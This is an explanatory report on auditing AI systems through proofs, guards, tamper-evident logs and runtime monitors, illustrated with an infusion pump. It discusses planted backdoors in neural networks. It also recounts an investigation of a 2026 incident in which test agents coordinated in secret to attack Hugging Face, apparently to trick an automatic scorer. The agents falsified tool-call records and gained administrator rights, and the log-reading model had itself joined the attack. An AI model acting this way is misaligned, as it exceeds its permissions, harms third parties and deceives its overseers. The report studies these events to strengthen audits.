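The pump's network avoids this problem because it is small enough for a slower tool to cover every case. If the proof of the change limit is valid, no hidden input can push a proposal above 1.5. But a planted flaw could satisfy the limit and still make the network propose no increase for one particular pair of readings, when the patient needs one.

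Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider ways to neutralise a flaw without finding it. Training the model a little further may not remove it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work, but only for someone who knows roughly how large the secret changes are. The developer could also prove that it ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers from a trusted source. This adds a lot of computation, and it suits a customer who rents computers better than one who pays for the developer's expertise.

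*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that a defender can sometimes neutralise a flaw without detecting it. Its methods query the suspect model and draw fresh labelled examples, then produce either a replacement for the whole model or a corrected answer for one input. An auditor who relies on this would have to assess the replacement, because the original model remains as suspect as before.

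### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. People sometimes cite Turing's result as evidence that nobody can prove an AI system safe.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the argument to an AI system that checks programs. In its simplest form, it concerns a checker $A$ that always gives an answer, possibly "don't know", and never makes a false claim:

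1. Someone writes a program $G$ that asks $A$ whether $G$ always stops.
2. If $A$ answers yes, $G$ runs forever. Otherwise, $G$ stops at once.
3. A "yes" would therefore be false, so $A$ cannot give it.
4. It follows that $G$ stops. Anyone who accepts that $A$ never makes a false claim has now proved this, though $A$ itself can't confirm it.

They conclude that if a system never makes false claims, and people accept that it never does, it cannot solve every problem that a human can provably solve. They add that their definitions are strict and that looser ones may still be useful in practice.

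The example also shows that undecidability does little to limit an audit. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an auditor may still be able to prove a given claim about a given program, as steps 1 to 4 do by proving that $G$ behaves well. Developers can also write programs with such proofs in mind.

The pump's network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons and then stops, so a complete tool can determine whether it meets the change limit, given enough time. For networks, the practical obstacle is usually how long the proof takes. An agent that may call tools indefinitely is harder to analyse, but a developer can guarantee that it stops by cutting it off after 50 steps.

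### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover outcomes as well as outputs. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

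The guarantee may be a proof that something never happens, or a proven upper limit on its probability. A weaker guarantee is an estimate that would reach the right limit if the computation ran long enough, though nobody can be sure how close it is at any given moment.

The main argument for the proposal is that tests miss things. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions that can change. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record is weaker evidence of safety if other drivers learn to cut in front of such cars. The paper also notes that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. This example supports using theory more than it supports formal proof, since bridge engineers rely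 largely on estimates and safety margins.

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof's guarantee applies to the model and not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) quotes his example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run without internal bugs, but no proof that the spacecraft would land on Mars or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

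Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that it doesn't have to. A model can specify a range for a quantity instead of an exact value, and a guarantee holds as long as the true value stays within that range. Researchers in formal methods call this a sound overapproximation.

The pump shows how this works. Suppose the guard never allows a single dose above 1.6 units. Between doses, the patient's body keeps a fraction $r$ of the drug already in the blood. The amount after dose $n$ is then

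$$c_n = r\,c_{n-1} + d_n \le r\,c_{n-1} + 1.6.$$

Upper bounds on $r$ and the starting amount are enough to limit every later amount. If $r$ is never above 0.8 and the patient starts with at most 8 units, the next amount is at most $0.8 \times 8 + 1.6 = 8$, and so is every later one. This answers another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees would need complete data about initial conditions.

But the proof can't establish that $r$ stays below 0.8. If a patient's kidneys are failing and $r$ is 0.95, the same doses can build up to almost $1.6/(1 - 0.95) = 32$ units. The limit on $r$ has to come from clinical data, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that data. Ammann is right that a rough model can support a firm conclusion, but as Dickson points out, the conclusion still depends on measurements.

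In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. For an audit, moving the problem can still be worthwhile. A kidney specialist can dispute the assumption that "the patient's body keeps at most 80% of the drug between doses," but may never learn of it if the developer doesn't write it down.

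Hatfield-Dodds also considers the weights of even a fairly small language model "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees and says the proposal is not meant to provide guarantees about the weights of large models. The verifier would check the AI system's proposed actions before they take effect. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes the same idea as a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world that would require a proof with each proposed action and block any action whose proof failed.

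An exchange between Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro about a machine that makes DNA shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro to require proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which is far beyond current biology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine does this, but the public would still depend on the board to approve only safe sequences.

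Dickson also doubts that anyone could guarantee that a chatbot will never misinform people. Ammann concedes this, because natural language is too open a domain, and instead suggests uses such as power grids and supply chains, whose science is well understood. Hatfield-Dodds's strongest objection, made in a comment on the post, is that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but point to the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are important. An auditor of a pump has little reason to worry about this, but an auditor of a language model should not treat successful proofs about pumps as evidence that proofs will work for chatbots.

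Ammann wants a monitor that compares the running system with the world model and switches to a cautious backup if they diverge. This would be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. In the pump, a blood test that found 12 units in a patient whose limit was 8 would show that the model was wrong for that patient, even though the proof was valid. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far when he replies that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee.

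### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Some researchers still want to prove properties of the language models themselves. One approach starts from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a network's behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of these computations to shorten proofs about small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer had one layer, and its only task was to find the largest number in a list.

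The claim was about the average accuracy of a network that picks out the largest number in a list, for example that it is right on at least 90% of lists. The obvious way to prove this is to run the network on every list. If lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ lists, about 17 million, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. If researchers know how the network picks out the largest number, they can bound its errors for many lists at once.

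*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program $V(\theta, E)$ that takes the weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and returns a proven lower limit on accuracy. A bad explanation weakens the limit without making it false, so an auditor could use the developer's explanation without trusting it.

In the experiments, a better understanding of the network gave shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the behaviour that the explanations left out, because a proof has to assume the worst about each unexplained part, and these worst cases add up. The transformers also lacked standard components of real language models, so the method is a long way from use in an audit. Even a proof of 99% accuracy would leave an important gap, because it would not identify which 1% of cases go wrong.

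### What the programmes have produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known programme based on the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, and Dalrymple directed it at first. ARIA had planned a separate effort, Technical Area 2, to build the machine-learning side of a general-purpose system. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that area as cancelled after a "strategic pivot". In an interview, ARIA (2025) said this was because the team had come to expect that many of the necessary capabilities would arrive soon by default.

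The programme has put its effort into tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (2026) describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other artifacts. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the planned demonstrations will focus mainly on cybersecurity and may include secure hardware, balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials. This is a sensible choice, since software has a more precise specification than most things and AI agents can do much of the tedious work. But it also moves the programme away from guarantees about how general AI systems behave, which the programme had apparently not yet demonstrated.

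Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. In January 2026, he said that the science needed to show that advanced AI systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, which relays his interview with The Guardian, quotes him as favouring efforts to "control and mitigate the downsides" as the next best thing.

### Proving the guard instead of the network

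For many systems, a developer can avoid most of the difficulty by proving a claim about a small program that limits what the network can do. Suppose the pump's guard receives a proposed change $p$ and passes on

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \le 1.5, \\ 1.5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first case the result is at most 1.5 because the guard has checked it, and in the second it is exactly 1.5. The proof needs no information about the network, so it holds even if the network has a billion weights, its additions happen in an unexpected order, or someone has planted a flaw in it.

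The auditor has to reword the claim, because the original change limit applied to the network's proposals. The new claim is that no change leaving the guard exceeds 1.5 units, which is closer to what matters for the patient.

Even a guard this short can fail because of its arithmetic. Floating-point formats include a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and every comparison of size with it is false. A guard written as "if $p$ is greater than 1.5, replace it with 1.5" therefore lets this value through. The version above catches it but then passes on an increase of 1.5 units, when holding the dose and sounding an alarm would be wiser. An auditor should ask for a proof about the compiled program that covers every value $p$ can take, including "not a number".

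A guard can also enforce the hourly limit. It keeps a list of the doses from the past 60 minutes and refuses any dose that would take the total above 10 units. The total starts at zero, falls as old doses leave the window, and rises only after the guard has checked the result, so it never exceeds 10. This proof assumes that the clock is correct and that the guard's memory keeps the list intact. If a power cut erases the list, a patient who has just received 10 units could receive another 10 within minutes. The proof also assumes that the network's software can't overwrite the guard's memory. A verified operating-system kernel can prevent that. Ammann cites one, seL4, but notes that such work has so far taken a great deal of labour.

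A more elaborate guard can hand control to a simpler program. In the "black-box simplex" design that Ammann describes, the guard lets the advanced controller act only while a cautious backup controller could still return the system to safety. The developer has to prove that the guard will switch in time and that the backup works, but not that the advanced controller is always safe. For the pump, the backup could be a fixed dosing schedule that a doctor has approved. The schedule has to suit the patient, and whether it does is again a medical judgement.

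None of these guards can prevent a harmful choice within the permitted range. The pump could deliver 10 units every hour, or 240 a day, to a patient who needs 20. A tighter limit would prevent some overdoses, but it would also block a large dose in an emergency.

Guards for language-model agents have the same weakness. Developers can prove that a guard refuses an agent's command to delete records, but the guard can't recognise a plausible email that persuades someone else to delete them. Ammann suggests accepting an AI system's answer only if the system also proves that no other answer would be correct. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it would have almost no room to hide a message. This might work for a delivery schedule with a single best solution, but not for a doctor's letter to a patient, which could be written acceptably in thousands of ways.

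## Testing whether runtime logs are complete and genuine

A proof about the pump's guard shows that the pump can't deliver more than 10 units in any hour while the guard works as designed. It doesn't show whether a technician had switched the guard off on the night of an overdose, so an auditor needs the pump's log to find out. The log helps only if it contains the relevant events and its entries are true.

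### What a log has to contain

An opinion piece from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that a record of what users asked an AI assistant and what it answered is only a transcript, though some teams assume it is an audit trail. In its example, a company's internal assistant correctly answers a question about executives' pay from someone who has no right to see the data.

An auditor who sees only the question and answer can't tell which files the assistant opened, whether anything checked the person's permissions, or whether someone had bypassed a safeguard. The auditor also can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model misreading a correct document or repeating a false one.

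The piece wants the trail to show who or what made the request, which data the system retrieved or refused to use, which controls were in force, and the exact model, settings and data at that moment. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add more for AI agents in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. They want logs to include the parameters and outcome of every tool call, as well as the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. For the pump and a hospital's language-model agent, the list looks like this:

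| Record | Infusion pump | Language-model agent | What an auditor can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the network file | Exact model and settings | Whether earlier proofs and tests concerned this system |
| Inputs | Both sensor readings | Full prompt, including the developer's standing instructions, and who sent it | What the system was responding to |
| Retrieved material | Dosing limits loaded for this patient | Each document or search result | Whether the fault lay in the model or in its sources |
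| Tool calls | Commands to the motor | Each command, with its parameters and result | What the system did besides answering |
| Guard decisions | Each proposal, and whether the guard passed, changed or held it | Each permission check, refusal and override | Whether the safeguards ran |
| Outputs | Dose delivered | Final answer | What reached the patient or user |
| Times | Time of every step | Time of every step | The order of events, and any limit per hour |

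The logging laws described earlier leave most of these choices to the developer. A developer can save space by logging a retrieved document's hash instead of its text. An auditor can later confirm that a given file is the one the agent read, but only if somebody has kept the file.

If several agents work together, an auditor must also be able to link their logs. Suppose one agent asks another to delete a patient's record. Without an identifier that both logs share, the auditor may see the deletion and never find the request. Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for linking the logs. They also cite Google's warning that detailed logs need their own protection, because they can contain users' private inputs and so attract attackers.

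### Estimating coverage

Log coverage is the share of relevant events that the log contains. An auditor can't measure it from the log alone, because the total includes events the log omits. Numbered entries help a little, since a jump from entry 4,115 to 4,117 means one is missing, but they don't reveal events that never received a number.

The auditor therefore needs a second source of information about the same events. For the pump, this could be the pharmacy. If the pharmacy supplied 500 units, 40 remain in the pump, and the log accounts for 430, then 30 units are missing from the log, which is three hours' worth at the maximum rate. The auditor can tell from this that something is wrong, but not when it happened.

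To estimate how complete a log is, the auditor can sample events from a source that the developer doesn't control and look for each one in the log. If nurses noted 200 doses at the bedside and the log contains 196 of them, the estimated coverage is 98%. But if the nurses wrote down doses only during the day and the logger tends to fail at night, the true figure could be much lower.

A high estimate of completeness is also much better evidence against careless gaps than against deliberate ones. At one dose every ten minutes, the pump delivers 52,560 doses a year. If someone deleted the three that harmed a patient, a random sample of 200 doses would include any of them only about 1% of the time. If a full second record exists, an auditor should have a computer compare every entry with the log.

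### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log with an entry for every dose may still be false because someone has changed the amounts. Cryptographic hashes make later changes easy to detect. A common hash function turns data of any length into a 32-byte value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash includes the one before. If $e_j$ is entry number $j$, $\ell_0$ is a fixed starting value and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, then

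$$\ell_j = H(\ell_{j-1} \,\|\, e_j).$$

If someone changes the third entry in a log of 1,000, $\ell_3$ and every later value up to $\ell_{1000}$ change. An auditor who holds the original $\ell_{1000}$ can recompute the chain and see that the final value no longer matches. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* proves that anyone who could build two different logs with the same final value could also break the hash function. So if a hospital and a regulator hold the same final value, the developer can't show them different logs without one of them noticing.

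The final hash is a commitment, a short value that fixes the content of the log without revealing it. Someone other than the log's keeper has to hold it, because otherwise anyone who changes the third entry can recompute the 997 hashes after it in a fraction of a second, and the chain will still look intact.

A hash chain is inconvenient if the auditor wants to check just one early entry, because every later entry is needed too. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. For four entries, with $h_i = H(e_i)$, the tree is

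$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}).$$

The root is the commitment. To show that $e_3$ is in the log, the developer supplies $e_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor hashes $e_3$, combines the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root. A log of four entries requires two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries, which would take the pump about 20 years to write, requires 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

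This lets a hospital reveal one patient's dose without revealing anyone else's. But a dose has few plausible values, and someone could hash them all to find the one that produces $h_4$. The logger should therefore add a random number to each entry before hashing it. To check the hourly limit, an auditor needs every entry from the hour and proof that they are consecutive, because a proof that one entry is present doesn't verify the entries next to it.

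Neither method detects a change made before the commitment. If the pump sends its root to the hospital once a day, somebody has up to a day to edit the log. Sending it hourly shortens that to an hour.

Neither method can detect an entry that was false when the logger wrote it, or an event that the logger never recorded. If the pump delivers 3 units and the logger writes 1.5, the tree will preserve the false figure. Digital signatures have the same limit. In the security proof in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures*, the attacker can have any event signed, true or false, and succeeds only by producing a valid signature for an event that was never submitted for signing. A faulty program that is allowed to sign entries can therefore sign false ones. Bengio and colleagues describe logs built with such methods as "tamper-proof", which is too strong because a hash doesn't stop anyone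 from deleting a file.

### Who should write the record

In general, the component that acts shouldn't write the only record of what it did. If the program that calculates the pump's doses also writes the only log, a single bug could double a dose and record the normal amount. A flow sensor with its own logger would show the difference.

An auditor can check a language-model agent's log against records kept by the tools it uses. For example, if a hospital's database logs every command it receives, the auditor can match each deletion in the database's log with a tool call in the agent's log. A deletion with no matching call means the agent's log is incomplete or someone else deleted the data. A call with no matching deletion may have failed, or its entry in the agent's log may be false.

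A record is more useful still if an organisation other than the developer holds it, because the developer can't edit it and the holder has its own reasons to keep it accurate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used its own logs to count about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

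Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had recorded the agents' reasoning in detail, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

A second party can record only what happens on its own systems, though. Hugging Face could record what the agents did to its servers, but investigators needed OpenAI's logs to see the messages the agents had exchanged inside OpenAI and the reasons they gave for attacking.

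### The METR and Redwood investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found when OpenAI let them examine those logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August.

OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

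The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The message board copy had about 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems themselves. The agreement limited them to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. They couldn't examine the full extent of the security breach, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the episode was part of a wider pattern.

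The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. According to The Decoder, METR had said before the investigation that a thorough inquiry would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. Without the main model, the investigators could study what its agents had done, but not test what they would have done in slightly different circumstances.

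### How 100 messages were used to estimate coverage

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's address. The investigators used the message board to find out how much this search had missed. Each message must have had an author, so a complete set would include that author's transcript.

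On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, leaving out shared files. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six, so the result depended partly on how carefully someone searched. The estimate is also very rough because it rests on only 15 messages. Three out of 15 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%.

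OpenAI then did the same with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity, so a report based on the transcripts alone could have missed most of the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and searched for every transcript in the period that mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They drew a new sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the exact action that had written each one:

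- For 93 messages, it found the author and the action.
- For six more, it found the likely author but not the action.
- For one, it found no author.

In some of the six cases, the transcript ended too early. In others, a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased the relevant part. A table in the appendix breaks these cases down. Its rows add up to 101, so one message seems to appear twice, but this hardly affects the estimate.

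An auditor can work out how precise the result is. With 99 authors found in 100 attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is the coverage $p$ at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{100} + 100\,p^{99}(1-p) = 0.025.$$

This gives $p \approx 0.946$. The upper end, where $1 - p^{100} = 0.025$, is about 0.9997. So the writers of between 94.6% and 99.97% of the messages probably appear in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues' figure of "well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess but slightly more than this sample can establish.

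The same calculation for the 93 actions gives an interval from 86% to 97%. That fits their estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Using a separate method, they also estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity.

These figures cover only the message board. OpenAI had selected the final transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the sample of messages came from the board itself. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both, and a larger sample of messages would not reveal it. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, for example through files on outside services, but they thought this was a small minority of the traffic.

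The true coverage is lower if the AI agent that did the matching sometimes attributed a message to the wrong author.

### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. This was a serious gap because the investigators had to establish which agent did something first and which agents copied others.

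They estimated when each step happened from moments when the agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for instance by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 60, they placed step 50 at 10:10. This estimate is wrong if one slow command took up most of the 20 minutes.

To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, half the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so most trials took place where the method works best. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

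This is good enough for a timeline measured in days. It would be much less useful for checking the pump's hourly limit, because a five-minute shift could move a dose into a different 60-minute window. A developer can easily avoid the problem by logging the time of each action as it happens.

### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contained tool-call records that agents had falsified. The agents did this mostly because they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the exercise. In any audit where a log affects a system's score, the system may have a reason to falsify the log.

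In this case, agents could reach some log files on their own machines, and many edited them. These edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI had recorded those separately. But the falsified tool calls were still in the transcripts. They were already false when the system recorded them, so hashing the transcripts afterwards would only have preserved them.

The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments. The agents didn't appear to tamper with their recorded reasoning, and some of it discussed the experiments openly. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler cases and found none, but say they can't rule them out. They think the true share is somewhat above 7%, partly because their search missed a case they already knew about.

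Agents could have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over computers that ran the store. The investigators consider this unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, they had no transcripts from those last days.

If the store had committed to its entries by sending a Merkle root to an outside party on the evening of 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether the copy still contained the same entries. 21 hashes would have been enough to check any one of the 1.2 million entries.

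### Letting AI agents read the log

The investigators could read only a small part of the data themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, or roughly 2.2 million words. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take nearly a century of full-time work.

They therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI donated the computing, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000. In each of 12 searches, the agents looked through every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches.

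Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to distrust the results:

- **Mistakes:** One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- **Bias:** The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it replied that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved.
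- **Deception:** GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The searches could also miss things or return false positives. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which were found only in follow-up work. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which three to six were real.

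The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without AI they could not have done the investigation in the time they had. Both points seem right, so auditors of large systems will probably have to use AI readers and measure how well those readers work.

An auditor can estimate how many falsified records a model misses by planting some in the data. If the auditor plants 50 and the model finds 40, it probably finds about 80% of such records, so 96 discoveries would suggest roughly 120 in total. The estimate is too low if the planted records are easier to spot than the real ones. The auditor should also check by hand a random sample of the records the model considered harmless, preferably against a second log.

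Using a different company's model as the reader would reduce the risk that it sympathises or colludes with the agents it reads about. The developer may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but an auditor could run a model with public weights on the developer's computers. This model might be less capable, but it could still check a sample of the main reader's work.

### Whether the terms were good enough

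OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the published version to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers where OpenAI had made cuts. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the noted cuts, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

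Some critics objected that three people with seven permitted questions couldn't properly investigate an incident of this size, and that the investigators should have been able to run the main model. Others said the report wasn't independent because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the same people next time. They wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious incidents, as happens after plane crashes. Several found it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack, because the method would fail if the models really were working together against their developers.

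METR's own assessment is more favourable. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and set an excellent precedent. They stand by their conclusions, but admit they were aware of the need to keep good relations with AI companies and not to discourage others from allowing such investigations, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

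The coverage figures support METR's view that its access improved greatly. The transcripts' coverage of relevant activity rose from about 30% to over 90% because the investigators measured the gap and kept asking for more. But critics are right that this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could have refused, and at first it preferred to continue with the smaller set because collecting more would take time.

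Some claims in the report are also much better supported than others. Thousands of messages support the claim that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack, and Hugging Face's records independently confirm that the attack took place. The claim that agents rarely tried to hide from people rests mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the transcripts, which is weak evidence about whether AI agents deceive people. A second team could test this claim with another model, but only if OpenAI has kept the transcripts and agrees to share them.

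## Checking invariants against recorded traces

Once an auditor has a log and an estimate of what it leaves out, the auditor checks whether the recorded doses stayed within the hourly limit. One night's log could be checked by hand, but a year's log requires a program.

Checking a system's recorded runs against an invariant is a form of runtime verification. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes the usual method. Someone writes the invariant in a formal language, and a tool translates it into a small program called a monitor. The monitor checks a trace, the ordered sequence of events from one run. It can do this online, while the system is running, or offline, from a recording. This takes far less work than a proof because the monitor checks only runs that happened and needs no model of the system's internals.

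The formal language is usually a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, and $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at some step, now or later. An invariant has the first form. For example, "the pump never delivers a dose while the guard is off" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{dose} \wedge \text{guard off}).$$

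The hourly limit needs more than this, because the monitor has to add up numbers over a moving window. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that temporal logic with only true-or-false statements cannot do this directly, and recommends a richer logic that can count and sum. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses such a logic for a very similar rule, which allows at most two operations of a device in any six hours. Replacing the count with a sum gives the pump's rule.

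### Running the hourly limit over a log

The monitor for the hourly limit keeps the same running total as the guard, but it reports a total above 10 instead of refusing the dose.

Suppose the log shows doses of 4, 3, 2 and 3 units at minutes 0, 20, 50 and 65. The highest total is 9, so the monitor reports no violation. But suppose the pump also delivered 3 units at minute 40 and the logger did not record them.

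| Minute | Dose | Total according to the log | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | 3, not logged | – | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 9 | **12** |
| 65 | 3 | 8 | **11** |

The patient received 12 units in under an hour, and the log looks clean.

A cleverer monitor wouldn't help. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the general condition. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be any two possible histories, $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ what the monitor sees of a history, and $b(\tau)$ the right answer about it. A monitor that is always right can exist only if

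$$\mathrm{obs}(\tau) = \mathrm{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

The pump fails this condition because its log is the same for the night with the extra dose and the night without it, but the correct answers for the two nights differ.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that an observer can detect a hidden fault if it always leaves some visible sign later. Suppose each log entry also gives the amount of drug left in the pump, starting from 100 units. The entries would read 96, 93 and then 88, although the last logged dose of 2 should have left 91. A second invariant, that the level falls by exactly the logged dose, would catch this. The auditor would know only that the missing 3 units left the pump between minutes 20 and 50. The total dose at minute 50 was therefore 12 units, unless the missing drug leaked out without reaching the patient.

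A monitor can also be wrong about a complete log, if the rule is slightly off:

- **Edges of the window.** Suppose the pump delivers 6 units at minute 0 and 5 at minute 60. As the developer wrote the limit, the earlier dose has just left the window and the total is 5. A monitor that includes both ends of the window finds 11. Kekatos and colleagues have a small mismatch of this sort in one of their own rules. The text requires consent less than 24 hours old, but the formula also accepts consent that is exactly 24 hours old.
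- **Attempts and effects.** If the guard held back a proposed 3 units at minute 40, and the monitor counts proposals as doses, it reports 12 units when the patient received 9. Ferrando wants the log to keep rejected attempts, but separately from completed actions.
- **Filtering.** Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If the auditor's script first removes routine sensor readings, an approval from ten events ago may appear recent enough.

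An auditor can catch many of these errors by running the monitor on a few short traces with known answers, including some with values exactly at the limit.

### Which rules a finite log can settle

A log ends, but the system it records may keep running. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A rule is false if no continuation of the log could satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise.

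| Rule | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No 60-minute window contains more than 10 units | Yes | No |
| The pump eventually completes a self-test | No | Yes |
| No dose before a nurse confirms the patient's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Every alarm eventually gets a response | No | No |
| Every alarm gets a response within five minutes | Yes | No |

The pump's hourly limit is a safety property, which means that any run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. A log with no violations is inconclusive, however long it is, so an auditor should write "no violation in the log up to 3 March" rather than "the pump complies".

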